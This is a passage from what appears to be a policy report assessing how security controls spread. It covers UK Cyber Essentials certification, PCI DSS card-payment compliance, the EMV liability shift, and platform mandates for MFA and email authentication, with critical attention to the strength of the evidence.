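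Nearly three-quarters of the certificates are renewals. In the year to June 2026, about 12,400 were new, while firms let about 12.5% of the previous year's certificates lapse. If both rates stayed the same, the total would level off at about 99,000 (12,400 divided by 0.125), when lapses matched new certificates. That would be about 7% of businesses with employees. The actual ceiling may be higher, since the annual number of new certificates has risen by 43% in two years.

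### How much growth the contract rule explains

The number of applicants who gave needing a certificate for a government contract as their main reason for seeking one rose from 4,352 in the year to June 2024 to 5,291 in the year to June 2026. This increase accounts for about 7% of the growth in certificates.

| Reason given | Year to June 2024 | Year to June 2026 | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
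| To give customers confidence | 10,219 | 18,301 | 61% |
| To improve security generally | 11,231 | 13,765 | 19% |
| Required for a commercial contract | 4,161 | 5,736 | 12% |
| Required for a government contract | 4,352 | 5,291 | 7% |
| Everything else | 2,970 | 3,054 | 1% |

The 7% is probably too low, because a firm hoping to win government work might say it got certified to give customers confidence. A government supplier may also pass the requirement on to its subcontractors, who would then cite a commercial contract. But even if every extra commercial contract in the table arose this way, the rule would explain only 19% of recent growth.

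The rule probably mattered more in the early years. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), a study for the government, 35% of surveyed users said they had first sought a certificate mainly because government contracts required it, which was the most common reason. The rule seems to have given the scheme a base of committed users, and other motives seem to have driven most of its growth since. Neither source can show how many of these firms would have certified without the rule.

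Muncaster also reported that, according to the government, no organisation had applied in the past year because a customer asked it to. This seems to be a result of how the application form was designed. The answer "required by a customer" had declined to zero by 2024, probably because the options changed, while thousands of applicants still cited commercial contracts.

### The 92% claim

In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK's cyber security minister, Clark, said the government could now prove that the scheme worked. His evidence was that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance.

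The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* limits this cover to £25,000 and to UK organisations that have a turnover below £20 million and have certified their whole business. A buyer therefore can't learn much from the figure about large suppliers, or about suppliers that certified only one department.

Neither the speech nor the NCSC's account describes the uncertified group in any detail. An earlier figure, 80% fewer claims in 2022, compared certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. The 92% figure probably comes from a similar comparison. Comparing organisations with the same policy helps, because both groups can claim for the same things, but the groups may still differ in other ways.

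Firms that apply for a certificate are probably more careful than average to begin with. The way they get insurance may also widen the gap in claims between them and other firms. Certified firms get the insurance free, so some may forget they have it and not claim when something goes wrong. If the other firms chose to buy the policy, it may have been because they thought they were likely to need it.

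The controls probably account for some of the difference, since they block common attacks. A 2015 study by Such and colleagues, which the evaluation cites, found that they dealt with 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it tested. But that study only shows what the controls can do when they are in place, and the insurance figures can't show how much of the 92% difference they caused. Comparing the same firms' claims before and after certification would be a better test.

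### What the 2024 evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. It also interviewed 33 of the users and wrote three case studies. Most of its results are opinions or users' accounts of what they did:

| Type of evidence | Result among users |
|---|---|
| Opinion | 82% were confident that the controls protect against common threats |
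| Opinion | 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected |
| Reported behaviour | 76% had taken security steps beyond the five controls |
| Reported behaviour | 15% required their suppliers to certify, and another 33% were considering it |
| Reported outcome | 8% had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% found it too hard to judge |

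The opinions are less impressive because organisations in the comparison group, which had never held a certificate, were about as confident in their security as those that had. Pye Tait Consulting put this down to likely overconfidence. Users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. If they were right, certification often confirmed security that was already in place, though some interviewees said applying had exposed gaps they hadn't known about.

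Of 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, a broader international security standard, but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the five Cyber Essentials controls. The sample is small, but it suggests that checking a short list of specific controls can reveal gaps that a general management standard misses.

The evaluation did not compare how often attackers broke into the two groups. The 8% figure, its closest measure of outcomes, gives little support to Clark's statement that organisations that require certification have fewer incidents through their suppliers.

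### Spreading it through large firms

The government's main plan for reaching more small firms is to have their biggest customers ask for the certificate. In October 2024, six banks and building societies, including Barclays and Lloyds, signed a joint statement with the government and the NCSC. The Record described this as a pledge to include Cyber Essentials in their supplier requirements, but Clark said only that they would explore ways to expand its role.

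In December 2025, the NCSC published the *Cyber Essentials Supply Chain Playbook*, a guide for large buyers. It advises them to group suppliers by risk, set a minimum standard for each group, write it into contracts and check who has certified. Buyers can use a free online tool to check up to 5,000 suppliers at once. The playbook warns that buyers who want a significant improvement "need to require it" rather than rely on softer methods.

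Its main example is St James's Place, a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus. The company reported about 80% fewer security incidents and attributed the drop to the controls. This is the best measured result from a private supply chain so far, but the company measured it itself, without a comparison group. It also had unusual power over its partners because their business depends on it, whereas a supplier with 50 customers can more easily ignore a request from one of them.

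About 60 organisations had signed the government's Cyber Resilience Pledge when ITPro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* covered its launch in July 2026. By November, over 230 had signed. Signatories promise to audit their whole supply chain for certificates, but they don't have to demand one from every supplier or hold one themselves. Under the UK government's *Government Cyber Resilience Pledge Information Pack* (2026), each board decides where the risk justifies requiring a certificate, and no one formally checks its decisions.

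The certificate data don't yet show an increase in large buyers' influence. In the year to June 2024, before the banks' statement, 12.6% of applicants needed a certificate for a commercial contract, compared with 12.4% in the year to June 2026. The data end before the pledge's launch, so any effect it has could appear only in later figures.

In November 2026 the government added funding that gives small and medium-sized firms 75% off if they haven't held a certificate in the past four years, bringing the price to £80–£125 plus tax (DCMS, *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands*, 2026). Chapman (2026), in *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification*, put this fund at £2.4 million, enough for about 6,000 firms. A second fund of up to £7 million will provide free certificates, and in some cases an adviser, to about 8,000 suppliers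 of pledge signatories by March 2029.

Together the two funds would reach about 14,000 firms, roughly 1% of the UK's small and micro businesses. Some would have certified anyway. The discount could at least produce better evidence than the 92% figure. It is first come, first served, so if the money runs out, the firms that applied just too late would make a good comparison group for the last firms to get it.

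### Speed and depth

Cyber Essentials can spread quickly where a buyer requires it, because suppliers and assessors have little to do. A small firm with modern equipment may only need to change a few settings before it applies. Checking a questionnaire takes far less skilled labour than a CMMC assessment, so the UK is less likely to run short of assessors. Complaints about the burden on small firms helped to stop CMMC, and the low price of Cyber Essentials makes a requirement easier to defend against them.

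The same simplicity limits how much a customer can learn from the certificate. A firm that stops patching the day after it certifies will break the 14-day rule once the next serious fix is two weeks old, but its certificate could stay valid for most of a year. The procurement rule warns buyers about this, and adds that certification is not an assurance of the products a supplier sells and doesn't protect against advanced, targeted attacks.

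The five controls also leave out much of what US agencies had to adopt after 2021. They don't include event logging or EDR, and the MFA rule doesn't require a phishing-resistant method. A customer that needs any of these from a supplier has to ask for it separately in the contract.

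## A private standard imposed by contract: PCI DSS on card payments

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose security rules on millions of businesses, mostly without a law behind them. A shop that wants to take their cards must agree to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), a list of controls for protecting card data. Visa released the first version in December 2004, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which the card networks founded, has maintained it since 2006. Two decades of assessments suggest that large firms usually have nearly all the controls in place, but that most can't keep every control working all year.

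### How the contracts work

A shop normally has a contract with an acquiring bank, which processes its card payments, and not with a card network such as Visa. The network binds the bank by contract, the bank binds the shop, and the shop is supposed to bind its own suppliers, such as the company that runs its online checkout. LexBlog calls this a "contractual waterfall". The PCI Security Standards Council only writes the standard. Its *If my business was deemed compliant but my system was still breached* (2012) tells breached businesses to ask the card networks about the consequences.

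If criminals steal card numbers from a restaurant group, the network can pass the costs down the same chain by charging the group's bank, which can then charge the group. According to LexisNexis' *Payment Card Industry Regulations* (2013), a merchant may face fines for breaking the standard, charges for the breach, a forensic investigation at its own expense, and the loss of its card contract. The bank also handles the merchant's card takings, so it can hold them back until the merchant pays. One bank threatened to cut off a chain of stores and put cash machines in all of them instead.

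The merchant must hire and pay the investigator but can't direct the work. According to Alston & Bird's *Retailers Beware* (2019), the investigator tells the card networks whether each of the standard's twelve requirements was in place and whether any lapse may have contributed to the breach. The networks may use these findings against the merchant.

The card networks don't publish their fines, but *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites industry reports of $5,000 to $100,000 a month. Fines in that range could ruin a café but would hardly affect a global retailer. The bank also has a reason to be lenient, because the merchant is its customer and could move to a rival. Park and Hastings recommend an independent supervisor and public disclosure of merchants' compliance, which would reduce that conflict of interest.

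Their evidence that tougher enforcement works is much weaker. They compare a 32% compliance rate for PCI DSS with 92% for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law. But they calculated the 92% from the number of penalties, a method that would show 100% compliance if the regulator never punished anyone.

### The requirements and who checks them

| Aim | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Secure the network and systems | 1. Firewalls and similar controls; 2. Secure settings in place of suppliers' defaults |
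| Protect card data | 3. Protect stored data; 4. Encrypt data sent over public networks |
| Deal with flaws and malware | 5. Protection against malicious software; 6. Secure software, including patching |
| Control access | 7. Access only for those who need it; 8. Identification and login, including MFA; 9. Physical security |
| Monitor and test | 10. Event logging; 11. Regular security tests |
| Manage security | 12. Policies, training and oversight of suppliers |

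Each requirement contains many smaller ones. Version 3.2.1, in force from 2019 to March 2024, had 252 detailed requirements and 417 test procedures. It required firms to install critical patches within a month and keep logs for a year.

The rules cover systems that handle card data and those connected to them. A merchant can reduce its compliance work by handling less data, for example by using terminals that encrypt the card number before it reaches the shop's network. This may protect customers better than more written policies would. But because the rules don't cover the firm's other systems, a compliant firm may have poor security there.

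How strictly anyone checks depends on the merchant's size. Visa's levels are typical:

| Level | Visa transactions a year | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 6 million | Full yearly assessment, by an outside assessor or a qualified internal one |
| 2 | 1 million to 6 million | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 3 | 20,000 to 1 million online | Self-assessment questionnaire |
| 4 | Under 20,000 online, or up to 1 million in all | Questionnaire, if the bank asks for it |

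Most merchants are at level 4, so the great majority assess their own compliance. Those that need an outside assessor choose and pay the firm themselves, as suppliers do under FedRAMP.

### What Verizon's assessments show

The longest public record of compliance comes from the telecoms company Verizon, which has a large business assessing firms against PCI DSS. Its main measure, "full compliance", is the share of organisations that have every control in place at an interim assessment, before the formal yearly one. Nearly all the organisations assessed had passed a formal assessment before, so the figures measure how many firms stay compliant rather than how many merchants have ever adopted the standard.

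| Year | Fully compliant at interim assessment |
|---|---|
| 2012 | 11.1% |
| 2013 | 20.0% |
| 2014 | 37.1% |
| 2015 | 48.4% |
| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2017 | About 52% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2019 | 27.9% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2021 | 38.9% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

The figures up to 2016 come from Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report*, and the later ones from its *2024 Payment Security Report*. An earlier edition dated the first three figures a year later, so the exact timing of the early rise is uncertain.

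The sample leans heavily towards big companies and excludes small shops that fill in a questionnaire. Verizon's *Data Breaches Linked to Lack of PCI Standards Compliance* (2015) describes assessments of Fortune 500 and large multinational firms in more than 30 countries. The 2019 figure is based on 334 reports from 60 countries, according to American Banker's *Full PCI compliance dips while security threats mount*.

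The fall between 2016 and 2019 looks real. Digital Transactions' *Full PCI Compliance Drops for the First Time in Six Years* noted that Verizon was adding about 400 reports a year. The average share of controls that firms failed also rose from 5.8% to 7.7%. Verizon blamed poor leadership and planning. Some newer requirements became compulsory in early 2018, which may also have contributed to that year's sharp drop.

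The later swings are less reliable. Verizon's *The state of compliance* (2022) attributes the 2020 recovery largely to a change in the sample. Asia-Pacific, where 85% of organisations were fully compliant, supplied 23% of the data that year, up from 9.3%. If its share had stayed at 9.3%, the overall figure would have been about 36% instead of 43.4%, so the changed sample accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

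Verizon's percentages for the twelve requirements are consistent with samples of 34 organisations in 2022 and 63 in 2023, which would mean that 11 were fully compliant in 2022 and 9 in 2023. With samples this small, the true rate of full compliance could plausibly have been anywhere from 19% to 49% in 2022 and from 8% to 25% in 2023. Verizon suggests that preparing for a new version of the standard distracted firms in 2023, but chance could also explain much of the drop.

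Full compliance is also an all-or-nothing test, like the one US agencies failed on their cloud settings. The average share of failed controls fell from 7.7% in 2019 to 4.5% in 2023, even as the share of organisations in full compliance halved. Some remaining gaps were serious, though. In 2023 about 38% of organisations fell short on vulnerability scans, 28% lacked a proper inventory of their equipment, and 25% failed the requirement to install critical patches within a month.

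### Why firms pass and then lapse

An assessor signs the yearly compliance report after the firm has fixed the failures the assessor listed, so the certificate describes the firm after those fixes. They took an average of 90 days in Verizon's *Payment Security Report* (2016). The bank may then ask for nothing more until the following year. Verizon found that most firms fell out of compliance within three to nine months, and in its 2015 study only 28% were still fully compliant less than a year after passing.

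Many lapses have ordinary causes. A firm may separate its card systems from the rest of its network, and then someone opens a new branch or installs a Wi-Fi router that reconnects them. Staff change jobs and nobody takes over their checks. Old equipment stops receiving patches.

Vulnerability scans are a particular problem because firms need a clean one every quarter. Security Management's *Payment Problems* describes firms that wait until the last month to scan and then find flaws too complex to fix within the 30 days allowed. A firm can't go back and run a scan it missed, so one quarter without a clean scan can spoil its record for the year.

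Controls that firms build once tend to last better than those that need repeated work. In 2023, 90.5% of organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, but only 47.6% fully met the requirement for regular testing, which has ranked last or nearly last for compliance every year for over a decade. Rule-makers who want lasting adoption should therefore prefer controls that stay on by default, and check the others more than once a year.

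A firm that must meet several standards may rush from one audit to the next. In the presentation *Beyond PCI*, Verizon consultant Breat calls the result a "peak and valley" curve, in which compliance rises before each assessment and falls afterwards. More audits could make this worse if they draw staff away from routine maintenance.

### Were breached firms ever compliant?

Verizon investigated nearly 300 card-data breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that no organisation was fully compliant when it was breached. This seems to be strong evidence that the standard works. If 20% of such organisations had been fully compliant at any given moment, and compliance made no difference to the risk, about 60 of the breached organisations should have been compliant.

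But most of the victims were unlike the firms in Verizon's compliance figures. Only about 9% of the victims Verizon investigated between 2010 and 2015 had ever had their compliance validated. The rest were probably never close to full compliance, so their breaches are weak evidence about whether compliance would have protected them. A fair test would include only the roughly 27 firms that had been validated. At a 20% compliance rate, about five of them should have been compliant. The chance of finding none would be about 1 in 400 (0.8^27), so bad luck is an unlikely explanation even for this smaller group.

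The more serious objection is that the finding may be circular. Vijayan (2015) reports that the Council rejected criticism of the standard by arguing that a fully compliant company can't be breached, so any breached company can't have been compliant. If investigators reasoned this way, they would find no compliant companies among those breached, however well or badly the standard worked. Verizon's 2016 report came close to the same reasoning when it said that, for a "compliant" firm to suffer a breach, specific controls must have failed.

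Hindsight makes the problem worse. An assessor checks a sample of systems without knowing which will matter, while an investigator knows how the intruder got in. The retailer Target passed an assessment in September 2013, shortly before thieves stole card data from its tills, and later said it expected investigators to find it non-compliant. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (2009) describes the same dispute at three payment processors. Some of these firms may have lapsed after passing, and some assessors may have missed existing faults. When compliance is judged after a breach, these cases are hard to distinguish from a failure of the standard itself.

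Circularity probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Verizon says its investigators were less strict than ordinary assessors, and they counted some partly met requirements as met. In 2015, victims' compliance was 86 percentage points below that of assessed firms on logging and 63 points below on secure software and patching, but about the same on encrypting data in transit and changing suppliers' defaults. Investigators who automatically failed victims on everything would not have produced this pattern. Selection could have, however, since firms that have never hired an assessor are probably less likely to keep good logs.

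A convincing test would record each firm's compliance before any breach, then compare the breach rates of compliant and non-compliant firms of similar size and type. If 1% of compliant firms and 2% of the others suffered a breach each year, the study would need about 2,300 firms in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Breat says Verizon alone has completed 20,000 compliance assessments since 2012, covering several standards, so a study of this size is feasible. The card networks are well placed to run it because they receive both compliance reports and the findings of breach investigations.

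A cheaper approach would be to give assessors anonymised evidence from breached and unbreached firms without telling them which firms had been breached. Direct tests of certified websites and of the companies that scan them also avoid hindsight bias, but they measure whether certificates are accurate, not whether compliance prevents breaches.

### Three years from publication to duty

The Council published version 4.0, the biggest revision since the standard began, in March 2022. Verizon's *An industry guide to PCI security compliance* counts 13 new requirements that took effect in March 2024 and 51 more that firms had until 31 March 2025 to meet. Firms therefore had two years to prepare for the first group and three for the rest.

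The wider MFA requirement was in the slower group. Version 3.2, published in 2016, already required MFA for administrators of card-data systems and for people connecting from outside the company's network. Version 4.0 extended it to nearly everyone who logs in to those systems, including ordinary staff in the office. The wider requirement took effect almost nine years after version 3.2 was published.

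Yearly assessments can add to the delay. A firm assessed in early March 2025, just before the deadline, might not have to prove that it met the new rules until March 2026, four years after the rules were published. By contrast, the UK's Cyber Essentials scheme announced its stricter marking of MFA about five months before applying it to new applicants.

The Council had reasons to move slowly, since the standard covers businesses worldwide and many of them rely on software makers to change their products first. Verizon reports that, despite the long notice, assessors were still seeing unfinished projects after the first deadline in March 2024.

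### Moving the cost of fraud instead

The card networks used a different method to get American shops to accept chip cards. Criminals could copy the magnetic stripe on an ordinary card and use the copy in a store. A chip produces a new code for every purchase, which makes a copied card nearly useless. Stores needed new terminals to read the chips, at an average price of $500 to $1,000 each in 2014, but most of the savings would have gone to the banks that issued the cards, because they usually bore the losses from counterfeits.

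Visa's *EMV Liability Shift* explains that from 1 October 2015, the loss from a counterfeit card fell on whichever party had not adopted the chip. If a customer's bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only swipe it, the shop generally paid. If the shop had a chip reader but the bank had issued a card without a chip, the bank paid. Shops did not have to buy chip readers, and a shop that sold little worth stealing could reasonably decide not to.

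| Date | US storefronts accepting chip cards |
|---|---|
| September 2015 | About 8% |
| September 2016 | 36% |
| December 2017 | About 60% |
| September 2018 | 67% |
| March 2019 | About 75% |

All these figures come from Visa's data. ATM Marketplace's *Visa charts 70 percent drop in card present fraud post-EMV* (2018) puts the count at 392,000 storefronts just before the shift and 2.7 million by the end of 2017, and PYMNTS gives 3.5 million for March 2019. If every storefront would eventually switch, this growth implies that adoption takes about four and a half years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is slower than EDR at US federal agencies, which took about two years, but much faster than two-factor authentication at UK businesses.

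Visa announced its plan in 2011, giving shops about four years' notice, but fewer than one in ten were ready when liability moved. *Americans Have Had Chip Cards for a Year* reports that in March 2016 four out of five merchants still hadn't switched on their chip readers, mainly because of a backlog in the certifications that banks required. Some merchants sued, saying their fraud bills had risen sharply while they waited. Visa then temporarily stopped banks from charging merchants for counterfeit fraud under $25. Like CMMC, the chip rollout had too few people to approve the work, but its deadline stayed in place and merchants paid for the delay.

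Visa (2018) reported that counterfeit fraud fell 82% at merchants that had adopted the chip. The chip itself probably caused most of this drop, because it blocks the method the criminals were using. But the figure overstates the benefit to the country as a whole, since criminals could take their copied cards to shops that still swiped them.

No group of American shops was exempt from the liability shift, which makes it hard to know how many would have bought terminals anyway. Petrol stations come closest. American Banker's *EMV's proving its mettle in counterfeit reduction* notes that the card networks postponed the October 2017 deadline for pumps because converting them was slow and expensive. Comparing pumps with shops would help to show the effect of the shift, but the higher cost of converting pumps would account for some of the difference.

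The shift was easier to enforce than PCI DSS because each payment record shows whether the shop read the chip. The networks could assign every loss without sending an assessor, and a shop gained nothing by claiming to have a terminal it didn't use. Liability is harder to assign after a data breach, because criminals may use the stolen numbers months later at hundreds of other shops, and payment records don't show whether the breached firm had patched its servers. Shifting liability therefore works best when each transaction record shows whether the control was used and the loss it prevents is easy to attribute.

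A chip also does nothing to protect a card number that a customer types into a website. Verizon's 2016 report noted that fraud had moved to online, phone and mail orders in countries that adopted chips earlier. In Britain, this kind of fraud later fell by a third from its 2007 level as shops and banks added fraud screening and extra identity checks. By 2019, web applications had replaced tills as the main cause of data breaches at retailers, according to Verizon figures reported by American Banker. Criminals now tamper with the scripts on checkout pages to copy card numbers as customers type them. Version 4.0 of PCI DSS requires merchants to track and authorise those scripts, but that requirement took effect only in March 2025, nine and a half years after the liability shift.

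## Platforms that require a control or switch it on

An online platform can check at every login whether a user has set up a control, much as a card network can check from each payment whether a shop read the chip. It can also refuse service to users who haven't set it up. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, gave developers a deadline to start using two-factor authentication (2FA) and then locked out those who missed it. It didn't need a law, an inspector or signed attestations to do this. Users of a platform still need notice and time to make the change.

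### Warn, switch on or refuse

| Move | What a reluctant user can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Ignore it | A browser message saying that a website's connection isn't secure |
| Default | Turn it off | Google switching on two-step verification for existing accounts |
| Refusal | Comply or leave | GitHub blocking developers who have no 2FA |

A platform can introduce a security measure as an option and later make it the default. In 2022, Google added a setting to its Chrome browser that tries to open every website over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, and shows a warning if the site doesn't support it. The user can click past the warning. The setting was off at first, but Google has since decided to enable it for everyone. The share of page visits using HTTPS had already climbed from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020 and then levelled off, so the new default can affect only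 the last few per cent of visits.

Defaults suit controls that the platform can set up without the user's help. Google can text a code to a phone number it already has, but it can't switch on a security key that the user doesn't own. Refusing access to users without the control also covers people who would turn a default off, but it risks locking out legitimate users and losing customers.

### GitHub's deadline for developers

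In May 2022, GitHub announced that everyone who contributed code on its platform would need two-factor authentication (2FA) by the end of 2023. The announcement came after attackers had taken over packages on npm, GitHub's library of JavaScript code, through developers' accounts that lacked 2FA. At the time, about 16.5% of active GitHub users and 6.44% of npm users had 2FA, according to GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer*.

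GitHub spent ten months preparing to require 2FA. From 13 March 2023 it extended the requirement to developers in groups, starting with small ones so that it could fix problems early. According to GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2023), each developer got 45 days' notice. After the deadline, a developer could postpone the prompt for up to a week. That week began at their next login, so that nobody came back from holiday to a locked account. GitHub then blocked access until the developer set up 2FA. Someone who logged in every day therefore had about 52 days to do so.

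GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of the contributors who received the requirement in 2023 enrolled in two-factor authentication. Some of the rest had probably abandoned their accounts. Among all active contributors, adoption rose by 54%. If that is a relative rise from roughly 16.5%, it would bring adoption to only about 25%, though the two figures cover slightly different groups. The requirement left out many active contributors because GitHub applied it based on what people did on the site, and its count of active contributors includes people who only comment on bug reports.

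GitHub's support requests about 2FA fell by a third. Account-recovery requests that needed a lot of staff time fell by 54%, because GitHub had automated much of that work. GitHub also asked users to test their second factor 28 days after setting it up, and says this helped 25% of users fix a mistake or replace a lost factor. Without such a check, a platform could lock out many users.

The published results don't include hijacked accounts, so they show that developers adopted 2FA but not how many attacks it stopped.

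### Google's automatic enrolment

Google has offered two-step verification, its name for MFA, to all users since February 2011. Seven years later, over 90% of Gmail users still hadn't turned it on, according to a Verge report cited in *Large-Scale-Exploit of GitHub Repository Metadata and Preventive Measures* (2019). In October 2021, Google told Fortune (2021) that it would automatically enrol 150 million accounts in two-step verification by the end of the year and require YouTube creators to use it from 1 November.

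Kim (2022, *Making you safer with 2SV*) reported that Google had enrolled over 150 million people in two-step verification (2SV) and required more than 2 million creators to use it. By October 2024, automatic enrolments had passed 400 million. Google enrols only accounts for which it has enough information, such as a phone number, so people who never gave one may not be enrolled.

In a white paper that month, Google also said that more than 70% of accounts belonging to regular users benefited from MFA. That figure appears to include people who had not enrolled in MFA, whom Google asks for a second proof only when a login looks unusual.

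Kim reported a 50% decrease in compromised accounts among the enrolled users. 9to5Google quoted Google as comparing them with people who weren't enrolled, though the figure could instead mean a fall from their own earlier rate. A comparison with unenrolled people may have a selection effect, since people who have given Google a phone number may differ from those who haven't. Automatic enrolment does remove the usual problem that careful people volunteer first. Google could get a better estimate by comparing accounts it had just enrolled with similar ones it was about to enrol.

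Google's 50% is far below the 99% that Meyer and colleagues estimated for Microsoft's business accounts. One likely reason is that Google was already challenging suspicious logins, so enrolment added less protection than it would have for accounts secured only by a password. MFA also does nothing against malware that steals the file that keeps a browser logged in.

### Cloud administrators

Anyone with an administrator's account on a cloud service can create, copy or delete a company's servers and data, so these accounts are more valuable targets than most email accounts. In August 2024, Microsoft announced that it would require MFA for people who manage its Azure cloud. CRN's *Microsoft Details Phased Mandatory MFA Rollout For Azure Users* describes two phases. The first covered administration websites from October 2024, though customers with complex systems could wait until March 2025.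 The second covered command-line and automation tools.

Google Cloud followed with a similar plan that November. Upadhyay (2024), in *Mandatory MFA is coming to Google Cloud*, promised to cover all users during 2025. Neither company kept to its timetable:

| Who must use MFA | First promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Users of Azure's administration website | October 2024 to March 2025 | In force for all customers by March 2025 |
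| Users of Azure's command-line and automation tools | Early 2025 | Gradual start on 1 October 2025 |
| Google Cloud business users with a Google password | Early 2025 | From 20 October 2026 for existing customers |
| Google Cloud users who log in through their employer's system | End of 2025 | Date still to be announced |

Microsoft said that it had enforced MFA at the Azure website for 100% of its customers by March 2025. That figure doesn't measure how many administrators already had MFA, how many got locked out or how many fewer accounts attackers took over. The rule exempts accounts that programs use to log in, since a program can't answer a prompt on a phone. Microsoft has since extended the requirement. According to AdminDroid, a software vendor's blog, it was due to start blocking anyone without MFA from the administration site for Microsoft 365, its office software, on 9 February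 2026.

Google Cloud has both delayed and softened its rule. Existing business customers whose staff log in with a Google password can extend the October 2026 deadline by 90 days, to January 2027, or opt out. Google had announced that it would refuse access to customers who didn't comply, but for this group the rule is now a default they can decline. The rule covers Google Cloud's main web console but not its command-line tool.

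The delays probably have both technical and commercial causes. Compulsory MFA breaks old scripts that log in with just an employee's password, and some administrators' settings prevent staff from enrolling. Large customers can also complain to a sales manager or threaten to leave, with more effect than a Gmail user could. Google Cloud gives business customers less time if they joined on or after 3 August 2026. They have 30 days before the requirement starts, which is reasonable because they have no old scripts to break.

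### Rules for bulk email

Email's basic design dates from the 1980s and lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards help receiving servers spot forgeries. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC checks that the domain in the "From" line matches the one that passed SPF or DKIM, and lets the owner say what should happen to mail that fails. The choices are "none" (take no action), "quarantine" (treat it as spam) and "reject". The owner can also ask for reports of failures.

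In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that senders of 5,000 or more messages a day would have to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) set a deadline of February 2024. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a sender who reaches the threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Microsoft introduced similar rules in May 2025. Google tightened enforcement gradually and began rejecting more non-compliant mail in November 2025.

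Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* says Google reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. Valimail sells email authentication, but outside scans also show rapid adoption. The *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* from EasyDMARC, another vendor, found valid DMARC records at 29.1% of the 1.8 million most popular domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) found a visible step in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived, which is better evidence that the rules had an effect than a steady rise would be.

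But most of these records don't stop forgeries, because the rules accept a policy of "none" as a minimum. In July 2026, only 46.9% of the domains with a DMARC record had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all failing mail. The most common record, which 58,064 domains published in identical form, specifies no action against failing mail and requests no reports. Berezin concluded that many owners had copied a starter policy to satisfy a checklist and never looked at it again.

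"None" can still be a sensible first step. An owner who goes straight to "reject" may lose genuine mail from a forgotten newsletter service, while the reports collected under "none" reveal such mistakes before mail is lost. Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, scanned 100,000 popular domains every day from April to December 2025 to see whether owners moved to a stricter policy. At the start, 19,625 domains were collecting reports without protecting all their mail. Eight months later, the owners of 2,225 of them (11%) were telling receivers to quarantine or reject all forgeries. At that rate, it would take almost four years for half of them to do so.

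The rules still help Gmail's users, because bulk senders must also pass the SPF and DKIM checks, which makes forged mail easier to identify. But a domain with its DMARC policy set to "none" does not instruct other email providers to quarantine or reject mail that fails the checks.

A government order can set a higher minimum for fewer organisations. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) proposes that Chile require 915 operators of vital services to reach "quarantine" within six months and "reject" within twelve, modelled on the US order BOD 18-01. The paper says five other jurisdictions closed similar gaps within 12 to 24 months of a binding measure. Google and Yahoo could also set a date after which "none" no longer meets their requirements.

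### Where platforms' power stops

A platform can enforce a control only on systems it runs. Microsoft can require MFA from someone who manages servers in Azure, but not from someone who logs in to an old payroll program on a company's own server. Platforms also leave out some systems they could cover. Gmail's sender rules protect personal accounts but not the business accounts Google hosts, even though Google handles incoming mail for 21.8% of popular domains that receive email, by Berezin's count.

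Users often choose the weakest option a platform allows. GitHub and Google Cloud both accept codes sent by text message. In its white paper, Google says such codes can block 66% of targeted attacks, whereas in a year-long study, no users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing. Banning text messages would shut out people who can't use a stronger method. GitHub still allows them but designed its sign-up pages to favour stronger methods, and text messages' share of second factors fell by almost 25% in a year.

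Platform requirements also depend on what a few companies want. Fewer hijacked accounts and less spam save a platform money, so its interests often match its users'. Bad publicity can also push it to act. CRN's *MFA Mandatory For Google Cloud, Android And Workspace Users In 2025* notes that attacks on Ticketmaster and Santander had drawn attention to cloud companies' MFA policies. But when a control annoys paying customers, the company can postpone it, and nobody outside can make it keep the original date. Concentration is another risk, because Google and Microsoft together receive the mail of 38.6% of popular domains. Berezin warns that a filtering change at either could affect the whole email system at once.

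### Making the platform the bound party

Governments could put a duty on platforms, as the US Congress did with payment processors to stop internet gambling.

CISA's voluntary Secure by Design pledge, which Google signed in May 2024, asks software makers to work towards seven goals, including wider use of MFA. More than 200 companies had signed when Google published its white paper, according to Google's *7 ways we’re incorporating security by design into our products and services*. TechCentral.ie reports that the three largest cloud companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all took the pledge and all began or announced MFA requirements in 2024. The pledge may have encouraged them, but so may the attacks that year, and Google Cloud still missed its dates.

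FedRAMP has more power, because it can revoke a cloud provider's certificate. Its new patching rules cover the provider's own systems, but it could also require providers to block federal administrators who try to log in without phishing-resistant MFA. Such a rule might have closed some of the gaps agencies left under CISA's cloud-settings order, since providers would have enforced the setting for every agency. It would still cover only services the government buys, whereas a legal duty to ship secure defaults can bind makers that never sell to the government.

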